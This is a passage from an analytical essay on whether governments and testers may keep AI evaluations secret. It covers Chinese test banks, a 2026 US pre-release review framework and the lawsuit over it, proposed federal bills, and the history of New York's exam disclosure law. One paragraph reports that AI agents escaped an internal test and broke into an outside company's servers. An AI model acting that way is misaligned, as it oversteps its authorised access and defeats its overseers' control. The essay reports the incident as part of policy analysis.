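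The EU and the two states distribute evaluation data differently. In the EU, the AI Office can receive a good deal of information about each test, while the public may receive nothing. In California, the state and the public receive the same short summary of the tests done before a release. Researchers in either the EU or California probably won't have enough information to judge whether a developer's test was any good unless the developer volunteers more.

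### China's question banks

China's rules come closer to regulating test content. In February 2024, its national cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, a technical document that sets out how companies should test chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in 2025.

Under the 2024 document, a company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from political content that the government bans to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions that the model should refuse to answer and one of questions that it should not refuse. The document calls for monthly updates to all three. To assess the model, the company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the main bank, and at least 90% of the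 answers must be acceptable.

The Chinese document sets the size of a test and the passing score, which the European and American laws leave largely to the developer. The document does not require companies to publish their test questions, but companies that register a model with the internet regulator normally include them in the application, so the regulator can check the questions as well as the result.

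Monthly updates keep a test from becoming outdated and resemble the corrections that Truong and colleagues recommend to testers. But Truong and colleagues assume that the tester hides the questions from the developer, and in China the developer writes them. A company can train its model on the whole question bank before drawing the 1,000 questions. A score of 90% would then show mainly that the model had learned the company's own questions.

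## Whether a government may judge a model by a secret test

These laws all require companies to disclose something about their tests to a government or to the public. The US federal government is also developing its own classified test. If an agency restricted a model because of its score on such a test, the developer could lose weeks of sales without learning the questions or how the answers were marked.

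Critics of secret tests usually rely on an argument like this one, even if they don't spell it out:

1. Anyone who bears a serious government decision must be able to contest its basis.
2. Nobody can contest a test without seeing it.
3. Therefore, a secret test cannot justify a serious decision.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one premise. Suppose the government runs the 1,000-task cyber test and blocks the model that scored 430, above the threshold of 400, but the developer believes the score is wrong.

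### Who may contest the decision

The first premise rests partly on fairness and partly on accuracy. The developer knows its model better than anyone and has the most to gain from finding a mistake, while the agency has less reason to look for one that would embarrass it. If a faulty grader like CVE-Bench's wrongly passed 40 attempts, the true score is 390 and the government had no reason to block the model.

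Some decisions can't wait for a hearing, however. Health officials may seize spoiled food before hearing from its owner, and a government might need to act just as quickly against a model that helps criminals break into hospitals. But the owner of the food can still go to court afterwards, and a developer whose hearing is delayed because the case is urgent should still get one later.

A defender of secrecy might also say that a company that volunteers for a test has accepted its terms. That is reasonable if the company can refuse without losing much, but less convincing if the government can stop the company's sales in other ways, because the company may then volunteer to avoid that.

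The premise also applies to members of the public, who bear the government's decision too. If faulty tasks lead the government to clear a dangerous model, the developer will not complain, and the people whom criminals later attack using the model have no way of knowing that the test was faulty. Letting them contest the test would require publishing it, since the government can't swear the whole public to secrecy.

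### Contesting a test without seeing it

The second premise is weaker, because a developer can challenge some parts of a test without seeing any items. A model that could complete exactly 40% of all such tasks would score 430 or more on a random set of 1,000 about 3% of the time. On a test of only 100 tasks, it would score 43 or more about 30% of the time. A developer that knows the size of the test, the threshold and its own score can therefore argue that a small test proves little, though it would have much more trouble arguing that 430 out of 1,000 was bad luck.

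The developer can also ask for a second test, since it still has the model and another tester could try it on fresh tasks of the same kind. If the model completed only 20% of those, the agency would have to explain the difference. But a second test can't settle the dispute if only the government knows how to measure the ability.

Someone else could also inspect the test on the developer's behalf. Judges can read secret evidence in private, but few could spot a fault in grading software. An expert with a security clearance could, but she would know less about the model than its developer does, and she could not ask the developer about a suspicious transcript without revealing its contents.

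British courts have faced this problem in terrorism cases. They use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent a person at hearings the person may not attend. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that such hearings can be fair if the person knows enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. For an AI test, that might mean telling the developer the test's design, the score and the kinds of task the model completed.

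A more defensible version of the second premise is that nobody can contest a test unless an independent reviewer can see it and the developer knows enough to help that reviewer. The conclusion then rules out tests that nobody outside the agency may inspect, but allows tests that are secret only from the developer.

### The Houston teachers

American courts have considered a similar argument about people's jobs. Houston's school district rated teachers by how much their students' exam results improved and used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. A software company, SAS, calculated the ratings with a program it treated as a trade secret. The teachers' union and several teachers sued, arguing that the district was violating the constitutional guarantee of due process. Under that guarantee, a government may not take away a person's property, including a secure job, without a fair procedure.

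In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith allowed that claim to go to trial. The district admitted that it did not check the scores itself and that teachers could not recalculate theirs. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, even though he had seen much more of the code than any teacher could. The district also refused to correct individual mistakes, because changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for everyone and might alter other teachers' scores.

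Smith did not order SAS to reveal its program. He reasoned that if a public body bases high-stakes decisions on a secret formula that teachers have no fair way to challenge, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The district might not be able to dismiss teachers on the basis of the scores while the formula stayed secret. The problem was that teachers could not check the scores, whether or not they were right. Smith rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable for any reasonable district to use.

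The case settled in October 2017 without going to trial, so it is weaker authority than a final judgment. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified.

Three differences make the case an imperfect guide to AI. A developer can have its model tested again, whereas a teacher can't repeat the school year. A secure job counts as property, but it is less clear that a company has a similar right to sell a model it has not yet released, though its claim would be stronger if the government withdrew a model already on sale. Finally, Houston was protecting a supplier's trade secret, while the federal government would cite national security, which courts give more weight.

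In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. A federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence behind the order, but not the classified evidence. If courts treated AI models in the same way, a developer could probably see the unclassified reasons for a decision against it, but the government could keep the test items secret by classifying them. What the developer could contest would then depend largely on which parts of the test the government classified.

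### The American dispute, June to November 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit over the policy, quotes both. Section 3(a) calls for the classified benchmarking process to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which the government may get up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model. Selected "trusted partners" can then use the model before the public does. The order does not say that the framework should be classified.

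The benchmark therefore determines which models go through the review but does not block a release by itself. A 30-day wait would still cost a developer about as much as the delay in the cyber example.

A week after the order, the press reported that the White House had told CAISI, the government's testing center at NIST, to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. In a letter to two White House officials on 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) supported involving the National Security Agency in testing but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and pointed out that CAISI had warned American companies about security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. CAISI had published an evaluation of a DeepSeek model as recently as 1 May, but by November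 it was no longer releasing its safety reports.

Meanwhile, the government had shown that it could act against a model quickly. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive, and Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never before used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model. The government then let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or explaining how it had chosen them. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Although the directive did not rely on the June order, a company that has seen this happen to a rival may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

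The White House finished the framework by early August and decided not to publish it. An unnamed official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August, officials went through it with a selected group of companies. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects what reporters learned from people briefed on those meetings:

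- The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but apparently does not define either term clearly.
- It does not cover open models, which anyone can download.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment and the company's own employees have restricted access to it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

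If the third point is right, a developer could not easily run its own tests during the review to check the government's result.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. One agency replied that it had limited resources and would need more than 20 days, and none produced any records. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the records' release by the end of the month, because new models were going through the review every few weeks. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents.

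On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. Another was a seven-page draft executive order, which the government cited as its record on the framework's legal authority. The other 28 were messages to AI companies identifying the trusted partners who could use a model before its release.

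Bot Mutiny, a news site, found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed for its report of 6 November.

Meanwhile, the White House had turned to another form of oversight. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Stan reports that the companies have since agreed to have minimum standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors will check whether each company's controls work, but the accord does not give them the job of checking the government's own test.

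### Items, threshold and rules

People on both sides of this dispute talk about "the test" or "the framework", but they are arguing about three kinds of information.

| Information | Official position | Risk if published | What a company could then contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items and answer keys | Classified | Developers could train on the tasks, and enemies could learn which attacks the government fears | Impossible tasks and faulty grading |
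| Threshold | Classified | Developers could aim just below it | A threshold set too low, or a score so close to it that luck might explain the result |
| Rules of the process | An official called them unclassified in August; the government withheld them on national security grounds in October | The government cites "grave damage to national security" | Favoritism, missing legal authority or uneven treatment |

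In the lawsuit, Protect Democracy asks for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies, the terms on which they take part, and the criteria for giving or refusing access to a model. It states that it does not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It argues, in a broader version of the first premise, that Congress can't oversee a program whose terms it hasn't seen, courts can't review a decision they can't identify, and a company left out of the trusted partners can't find out why.

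The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks for somewhat more. It accepts that the government should hide details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but it wants the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria to be public. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, similarly argues that classifying the benchmark may be justified but hiding the process is not.

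Of the three, the threshold is the hardest to classify as public or secret. A developer that knew the threshold but not the tasks could not get below it with a superficial fix, but it could leave a smaller margin of safety. A foreign government might also learn from the threshold how much danger the United States is prepared to accept. Those risks seem small for a general statement of the threshold, such as "can break into a well-defended company network without help". OpenAI already publishes similar descriptions for its own risk levels. An exact figure like 400 out of 1,000 would mean little to anyone who did not know how hard the tasks were.

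The government's best argument for withholding the rules is probably about the trusted partners. Their names come from customer lists that companies gave the government in confidence, and hackers could use a public list to learn where to find a powerful unreleased model. This is a good reason to hide the names, but not the criteria for choosing the partners.

The government relies on three exemptions to withhold the framework itself. The first covers only properly classified national security information. This seems to conflict with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified, although the government may have classified it later. The second relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share about cyber threats. It could cover a passage based on such information, but it seems unlikely to cover all seven pages.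 The third protects internal advice and presidential communications. It usually fits a draft better than a finished policy, and officials had already shown this policy to outside companies.

Some of the framework may still be sensitive. For example, a description of the high-security environment might help someone steal a model. The government could black out that passage and release the rest, as the Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to do where they reasonably can. In its letter, the government claims that no part of the 60 pages can be separated. The European Commission, by contrast, has published the procedure under which it may test a company's model.

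Outsiders have already raised objections to the rules that don't depend on the test items, but they could do so only because somebody told a reporter some of what the framework says. One objection is that if open models are exempt, the government could review a closed model and ignore an equally capable one that anybody can download. One of the declarations that Protect Democracy (2026) filed with the suit cites an article arguing that the review should cover open models too.

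Secrecy about the process also makes it harder for outside testers to decide what to work on. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report about six weeks later. On the same day, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of what the agents had done. Protect Democracy points out that neither companies nor outside testers can tell whether the government's review checks for this kind of escape. Nobody outside the government would know to object if it doesn't.

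The Cato Institute argues that people want a government to test models so that someone other than the developer has checked the developer's claims. It adds that when the criteria and the results are both secret, the public learns very little from a pass, and a refusal may look like political punishment even when it is justified.

### What bills in Congress would change

Bills before Congress or in circulation would give developers a clearer way to contest a decision than the June order or the accord does. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

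The act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, without notice if the danger was too urgent. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A developer could lose up to 135 days of sales before the first renewal if a final order followed a provisional one.

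Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. No federal body could use any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If these rules had been law in June, Anthropic could have argued that the government had to use this procedure instead of an export-control directive, provided the directive was issued because of such a risk.

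The summary doesn't specify how much detail the "basis" must contain. It could be a statement that the model failed a cyber test, or it could be the whole test. But a bare score would be poor evidence at a hearing where the Secretary has to prove the case. The developer could ask how a score of 430 shows that a catastrophe is imminent, and the government would have to explain the test's design to answer.

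The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also have officials check the tests before anyone uses them. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. An organization applying for a license would have to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use, and officials would grant it only if they found every part of the plan adequate. They could take advice from expert panels, and they would have to revoke the license if the methods became obsolete. This would give a regulator, but not the developer, a chance to find faulty tests without making them public.

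Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would require the government to go to court before blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

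The department could not act on that report alone. It would have to persuade a federal court with its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. This is the strongest protection available to a developer facing a secret test, because a judge who cannot defer to the tester will want to know what the test contained, and the government would probably lose if it refused to show her.

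Under this protection, a dangerous model could stay in use while the lawyers argued, and the government might drop a well-founded case to avoid showing classified tasks to a court. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft requires the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. The draft also sets no standards for evaluators, which could certify themselves. Hashim argues that the draft might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now, and sees it as a company's attempt to protect itself after being targeted by the government. Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June. After the criticism, it promised to revise the parts that override state laws.

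The choice between the two bills depends partly on which mistake is worse. If the government wrongly blocks a model for 45 days, the developer loses money and its customers lose a useful product. If a court takes three weeks to block a model that can help people make a pathogen, the harm may be permanent. That favors letting the government act first, as the FRONTIER Act does, as long as the developer gets a prompt hearing at which someone independent can examine the test.

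Both procedures start only when the government wants to stop a model, so they don't help a member of the public who believes that a faulty test has let a dangerous one through. The FRONTIER Act would give that person some information by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and redacted reports from annual audits. But those audits would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, and it could do that perfectly while using a test full of mistakes.

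## How standardized exams handled the same conflict

Exam makers faced this conflict decades before AI evaluators did. Students wanted to see which questions they got wrong, critics wanted to check the exams for mistakes and bias, and exam makers wanted to reuse questions. In 1979 New York State passed a law that made exam makers publish questions after each exam. The resulting lawsuits ran into the 1990s, and the state ended up with rules that make some questions public and keep others secret.

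### Why exam makers reuse secret questions

The SAT, an exam for admission to American universities, takes place on several dates a year. Some editions of the exam, called forms, turn out slightly harder than others. Universities compare applicants who took different forms, so the exam maker has to adjust the scores so that a given score means the same on every form. This is called equating.

One common way to make scores comparable between forms of an exam is to reuse some old questions in the new form. Suppose an exam has 100 questions, and 20 of this year's also appeared last year. This year's students average 62, compared with 60 last year. Either the students are better or the new form is easier, and the 20 shared questions help to show which. This year's students got 13 of them right on average and last year's got 12, so this year's group is slightly stronger. One extra question in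 20 corresponds to five in 100, so this group would probably have averaged 65 on last year's form. They averaged only 62 on the new one, so it must be about 3 points harder, and the exam maker adds 3 points to everyone's score.

Now suppose the exam maker had published last year's form, and this year's students had memorized some of the answers. They would get 16 of the shared questions right instead of 13, but do no better on the other 80.

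| | Last year | This year, shared questions secret | This year, shared questions published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the 20 shared questions | 12 | 13 | 16 |
| Average on all 100 questions | 60 | 62 | 65 |
| Estimated average on last year's form | 60 | 65 | 80 |
| Points added to each score | 0 | 3 | 15 |

Three extra right answers raise the average reported score by 15 points, from 65 to 80. Three of those points come directly from the memorized answers. The other 12 come from the adjustment, because the exam maker wrongly concludes that the students are much stronger and the new form much harder. Even a student who never looked at the published questions would gain 12 points. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010), in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, warn that an error in equating can affect the scores of all examinees.

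Real exams use more refined methods, and a careful exam maker would notice that 20 old questions had suddenly become easy. But if it threw them all out, it would lose the link between this year's scores and last year's. An exam maker that published every question it used would have this problem every year.

A test maker could get around the conflict between disclosure and secrecy by including questions that don't count towards anyone's score. It could keep these questions secret and use them to link one form of the exam to the next. It could also try out a whole section of a future exam this way, to learn how hard the section is before any score depends on it. But students would spend exam time on questions that don't benefit them.

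Reusing questions also saves work. Up to half of the questions on the American Medical College Admission Test (MCAT) appeared in more than one version of the exam, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Ass'n of Am. Med. Colls. v. Mikaelian* (1983). The number of good questions anyone can write on a subject such as general science may also be limited, although New York and the exam's owner later disagreed about whether publication would seriously deplete the supply.

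### New York's "truth in testing" law

New York's legislature passed the law after intensive lobbying by consumer and civil-rights groups, according to Education Week (1990). It covers exams that candidates pay for and that universities or professional schools use to select students. Exam makers had three main duties:

- They had to give the state their research on an exam, including studies of its validity and fairness.
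- Within 30 days of releasing the results, they had to file every question that counted towards the score, the correct answers, and the rules for converting right answers into final scores.
- Within another 90 days, they had to offer each student a copy of the questions, the student's own answers and the correct ones.

Everything the state received became a public record, so the law required exam makers to disclose both test design and test content. It also gave each student item-level results. Release was delayed, but only by weeks, and exam makers could not wait until they had finished using the questions.

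The current text of the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents* also covers complaints. When a student or university writes to challenge a question the exam maker has filed, the exam maker must put the letter and its reply in a file, and anyone can ask for copies. An AI tester could keep a similar file for a secret test, with the test items blacked out, so that outsiders could at least see how many complaints it received and how it answered them.

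The testing companies fought the law. They warned that it would raise the cost of exams and force them to offer fewer test dates, especially for students whose religion kept them from taking exams on Saturdays.

### Test dates, costs, errors and scores

The companies were right about the dates. Before the law, the College Board, which owns the SAT, offered seven Saturday exams a year, each with an alternative date, according to JTA's *Strategy Developed to Protect Rights of Observant Students*. By 1990 it offered four dates with disclosed tests in New York, Education Week (1990) reported. The College Board also announced that it would cancel nine of its 14 single-subject achievement tests in the state because it could not prepare enough forms. The state then changed the law to help keep these smaller exams, according to JTA's *New York State Law to Benefit College Bound Jewish Students*.

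But the companies had some control over whether their prediction came true. The law applied only to exams taken in New York, so a company could keep a form secret by using it only in other states. The companies behind the SAT and two other large exams told a court that they had done this, cutting test dates in New York while adding them nationwide. These three exams therefore still had unpublished forms, and the SAT's survival under the law doesn't show that it could have survived without them. The same court noted that the owner of the main business school exam, by contrast, had disclosed all its forms through the 1980s, but that owner cut the number from four a year to two in 1991, once an agreement with the state allowed it.

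The effect on cost is harder to judge. New York's lawyers complained that the companies never told the court how many hours it took to make a test form, how much of each student's fee paid for questions, or how much they earned by selling old forms in bookstores. But companies that had opposed the law later adopted disclosure nationwide, so they could evidently afford to publish some forms.

Students soon found mistakes. In the fall of 1980, Daniel Lowen, a high school student in Florida, took the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT. One question described two pyramids, one with a square base and one with a triangular base, whose triangular faces were all the same size. It asked how many faces would show if the pyramids were glued together along one triangle. The official answer was seven: five faces plus four, minus the two that disappear. Lowen answered five, which was correct because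 in two places a face of one pyramid lines up with a face of the other to make a single flat surface. After he learned that the graders had marked him wrong, his father built a model to check. The exam's makers eventually raised the scores of about 240,000 students.

That question had passed review by professional question writers. A study of how well PSAT scores predict success at university would have been very unlikely to expose the error, because one bad question barely affects the results. Somebody had to work through the question and compare their answer with the answer key, as FutureHouse did with Humanity's Last Exam.

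Students can also catch scoring errors. In October 2005, faulty scanning gave more than 4,000 students SAT scores that were too low, and the problem was discovered after two of them asked for a check by hand. *Testimony of Robert Schaeffer Before the New York Senate Higher Education Committee* praised New York's law after that episode but called it "an anomaly" because most of the industry's work remained hidden.

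Publication seems to have had little effect on students' later scores. Stricker (1982), in *Test Disclosure and Retest Performance on the Scholastic Aptitude Test*, studied random samples of New York students who sat the SAT in May 1981 and again in October. Some received the published material from their May exam and others did not, and the material made no appreciable difference to their October scores. Because the material was given out at random, this is good evidence that seeing one old exam gives students little general advantage. But the October exam was a different form, so the study does not show what would happen if the old questions were reused.

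### The copyright suits

The Association of American Medical Colleges, which owns the MCAT, sued New York in 1979. It argued that federal copyright law let it decide whether to publish its exam, and that a state could not override that right. In January 1980 Judge Neal McCurn of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York barred the state from applying the main disclosure rules to the MCAT while the case went on. He made that order permanent ten years later in *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Carey* (1990).

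The case depended on "fair use", the rule that lets people copy protected work without permission for certain purposes. A court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. New York had a good purpose, which was to let the public check the exam, but the exam was unpublished and the state wanted all of the scored questions. Much therefore depended on whether a question would still have any value to the association once it was public.

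New York's expert, Walter Haney of Boston College, argued that if enough old questions were public, students would find it easier to learn the subject than to memorize the questions, and the exam maker could reuse some of them. He also thought statistical methods could correct for any remaining effect on scores. Judge McCurn found this evidence too equivocal, but in *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Cuomo* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that he should not have dismissed it without a trial and overturned his ruling. The MCAT kept its protection while the case continued.

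McCurn had also held that a copyright owner should not have to change how it works to accommodate the state. The appeals court disagreed, finding the law's aims so valuable that "some accommodation by the copyright owner may be legitimately expected". Judge Mahoney, writing separately, went further. He thought New York could ask the owner of an exam to give up a little of its copyright in exchange for the privilege of ranking applicants in the state. A government could offer a similar bargain to a company that sells AI tests, letting its scores count for legal purposes only if it allows somebody to inspect the test.

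The College Board and other exam makers brought their own suit in 1990. New York agreed to a compromise while the case was pending. The SAT would be given on six or seven dates in the state, two or three more than before, and the College Board would publish four of the forms. The two sides reached similar agreements every year until 1995. That year, the companies behind the SAT and the Graduate Record Examination wanted to publish fewer forms, and the state refused.

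In *College Entrance Examination Bd. v. Pataki* (1995), McCurn ruled for the companies in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York. He had turned down a similar request from the owner of the business school exam three years earlier, but it had since become clear that the burden of proving fair use fell on the state, not the exam's owner. Haney's evidence had also become less helpful to New York, because he said under questioning that he would not recommend reusing published questions without more research. McCurn concluded that the questions lost most or all of their value to the companies once the public had seen them.

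Neither side had much research to support it. The court knew of only one study on the reuse of published questions, a 1983 study of an exam in English as a foreign language. It predicted that the effect of publication would become negligible as more forms came out. The companies replied that this was speculation and was meant to apply only to the tests colleges use to place students in classes. New York answered that the companies controlled the exams and the data, so it was their own fault that nobody had done better studies. AI testers could end up in the same position if they keep their items secret and never measure how much publication would harm their tests.

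McCurn's order favored secrecy but gave the companies less than they had asked for. The College Board still had to publish up to four SAT forms a year. It could add test dates with secret forms if it warned students in advance that they would not receive the questions. McCurn also kept the duty to file research on the exams, because the companies could not explain how this would hurt them. The order therefore protected only part of the exams' content, and their design had to stay public.

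The order was temporary, but in 1996 the legislature wrote the four forms into the law (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill S8639C*, 2018). The current law also has a separate rule for the MCAT.

| Exam | Forms the exam maker must disclose |
|---|---|
| SAT or ACT (a rival exam), seven or more regular dates a year in New York | Four a year |
| SAT or ACT, four to six regular dates | Three a year |
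| SAT or ACT, three or fewer regular dates | One for each date |
| MCAT | One every four years |
| Exams with fewer than 2,000 candidates a year in New York | At least one every three years |

Disclosing even one form can expose faulty questions. The MCAT had about 300 questions in 1991. If 1% of the questions in a large pool are faulty, a form of that length has a 95% chance of containing at least one, compared with 5% for the five samples in the EU's code of practice. But under the four-year rule, a faulty question could affect several years of applicants before anyone outside saw it.

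### A reviewer chosen by the other side

The lawsuits over exams were about making the tests public. A dispute at a Detroit electricity company led to a different arrangement, in which one qualified outsider would see the test.

Detroit Edison used psychological aptitude tests to decide which workers could move into certain jobs. When it rejected some workers because of their scores, their union filed a grievance and asked for the tests, the answer sheets and the scores. The company's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the company had already given the union two studies of the tests' validity, an explanation of how it weighted the parts, and 146 sample questions similar to the real ones.

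Detroit Edison refused to give the union the actual test questions because it feared they would spread among future candidates. It offered instead to show them to a qualified industrial psychologist acting for the union (*N.L.R.B. v. Detroit Edison Co*, 1977), and an administrative judge adopted this proposal. But the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes, ordered the company to give the tests directly to the union and required the union to keep them secret. An appeals court upheld that order, but Judge Weick dissented. He pointed out in *National Labor Relations Board v. The Detroit Edison Company* that the company's psychologists held the test papers and that even its managers could not see them.

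In *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the company, which the National Labor Relations Board had ordered to give its tests directly to the union. The board had told the union not to copy or misuse the tests, but a court might have been unable to punish the union for disobeying because it was not a party to the court case. Someone might also have leaked the questions by accident. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit then refused to enforce the order to deliver the tests directly to the union in *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company*.

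The psychologist would have worked for the people challenging the test. An auditor hired by the tester has less reason to look hard for faults and may want to be hired again. In the 1,000-item cyber test, the developer could similarly name a researcher to read the tasks and transcripts and report, for example, that the grader had wrongly passed 40 attempts. She would need a duty of confidentiality that a court could enforce against her personally, because the board's order was weak on this point. She would also have to stay away from the developer's training work for some time afterwards.

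The 146 sample questions would not have given her a good substitute for the real ones. They show what a test looks like, but the real questions can be full of mistakes even when the samples written for outsiders are perfect.

### Reading the questions under supervision

Congress gave the public access to the National Assessment of Educational Progress without publishing the test. A sample of American schoolchildren takes this federal test, which produces results for states and other large groups but no scores for individual children. Since 2002, federal law has given parents and other members of the public the right to see its questions, including those in current use.

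Visitors must ask in writing, and officials have 45 days to arrange access in a secure place convenient for both sides. Nobody may copy or remove a question. If the government plans to reuse a question, it can refuse to publish it for up to ten years after its first use. Anyone who knowingly discloses secure questions without permission can face a felony charge.

A visitor could have found the pyramid mistake under these rules by solving the problem in her head or on paper that she left behind. She could then have complained to officials, but if they disagreed, she would have had trouble proving her point because she could not show the question to a mathematician or a journalist. The arrangement also relies on visitors having little to gain from memorizing questions, which is a reasonable assumption for a test that gives no student a score.

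An AI developer would have much more to gain. If it sent 20 employees to read the cyber test and each memorized 50 different tasks, it could reconstruct all 1,000. A tester that copied the federal rule would have to exclude people who work for developers, or show each visitor only a small random sample. For an agent test, visitors would also need to run the software, because reading the tasks would not reveal faults like those in SWE-Lancer and KernelBench.

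### Registering a secret test

American copyright owners generally have to register a work before they can sue someone for copying it. Registration normally requires giving the Copyright Office a complete copy, which the public may inspect, so an exam maker would have to reveal its questions to protect them.

The office therefore has a special rule for a "secure test". Its staff review the test and return it, keeping only enough to identify the work. Since 2017, applicants have sent a copy with the sensitive parts blacked out and shown the full version to an examiner separately. A federal appeals court upheld an earlier version of the rule in a 1982 case about the bar exam.

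This procedure protects the exam maker more than it helps a critic. The copyright examiner checks whether the work qualifies for registration, not whether the answers are right. But the public record names the owner, so if someone had registered the FrontierMath problems in November 2024, the entry should have listed OpenAI, and mathematicians could have learned of its role before January.

Many AI tests might not qualify as secure tests. The definition that McCurn quoted in 1995 covers tests that people take under supervision at particular places on particular dates. It also requires the exam maker to account for every copy and then destroy it or lock it away. A tester that sends its questions to a developer's servers cannot account for every copy.

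### How AI tests differ from exams

Students forget most of what they read in an exam, but a determined person can still reproduce many of the questions. Viken Mikaelian, who ran a coaching company, took the MCAT eight times, and the medical colleges identified 879 questions in his practice material as their own. He would have seen at most about 2,400 questions, at roughly 300 a sitting. An AI developer that logs its prompts could collect every question in a single run, and testers may run the same questions thousands of times on dozens of models.

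Haney's case for reusing published questions also depends on the limits of human memory. A student facing 15,000 old questions might decide that learning chemistry is easier than memorizing them. A model can easily train on all 15,000, so publishing more questions doesn't make memorization less worthwhile. At best, training on so many varied questions would also teach the model some chemistry.

Equating two versions of a test, however, is easier for AI. An exam maker can't compare two forms by giving last year's students this year's form, because they have learned more since. An AI tester can run last year's model on the new test, as long as someone has kept the model unchanged. If five older models averaged 400 on the old cyber test and 380 on a new one, the new test is probably a little harder, and the tester could lower a threshold of 400 to about 380. The two tests would not need to share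 any questions, so the tester could publish the old one and still compare the results. This works only if none of the five models had trained on the old items. If they had, their old scores would be too high, the new test would look harder than it is, and the tester would lower the threshold too far.

Exam makers can also spread the cost of new questions over many fee-paying candidates. Makers of small exams can't do this, so New York requires them to publish less often. A specialized AI test may examine only a few dozen models a year, and a single company that wants the test may end up paying for most of it.

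Truong and colleagues use the SAT as their example of a test with private content and public design. It fits in many ways, since the College Board keeps the questions secret until exam day and publishes detailed specifications, along with studies of how well scores predict university grades. But for decades it also published several complete forms a year after the exams, with the answers, and kept the rest secret for possible reuse. Students found the pyramid mistake because of this publication, so the SAT's record supports releasing old questions as well as hiding current ones.

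American students have taken the SAT on computers since 2024, and different students see different questions. New York's law still defines the SAT's "regular" dates as paper-and-pencil ones, so on a literal reading the College Board may no longer have to publish any test forms there. New York required the owners of earlier computerized exams to file questions from the pools their computers drew on. They had to file a whole pool in 1996, then enough questions to fill one paper form in 1997, two in 1998 and six in 1999. A similar rule could apply to an AI test that draws its questions from a large pool, although the tester would have to keep replacing the ones it published.

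## Bank stress tests and vehicle emissions tests

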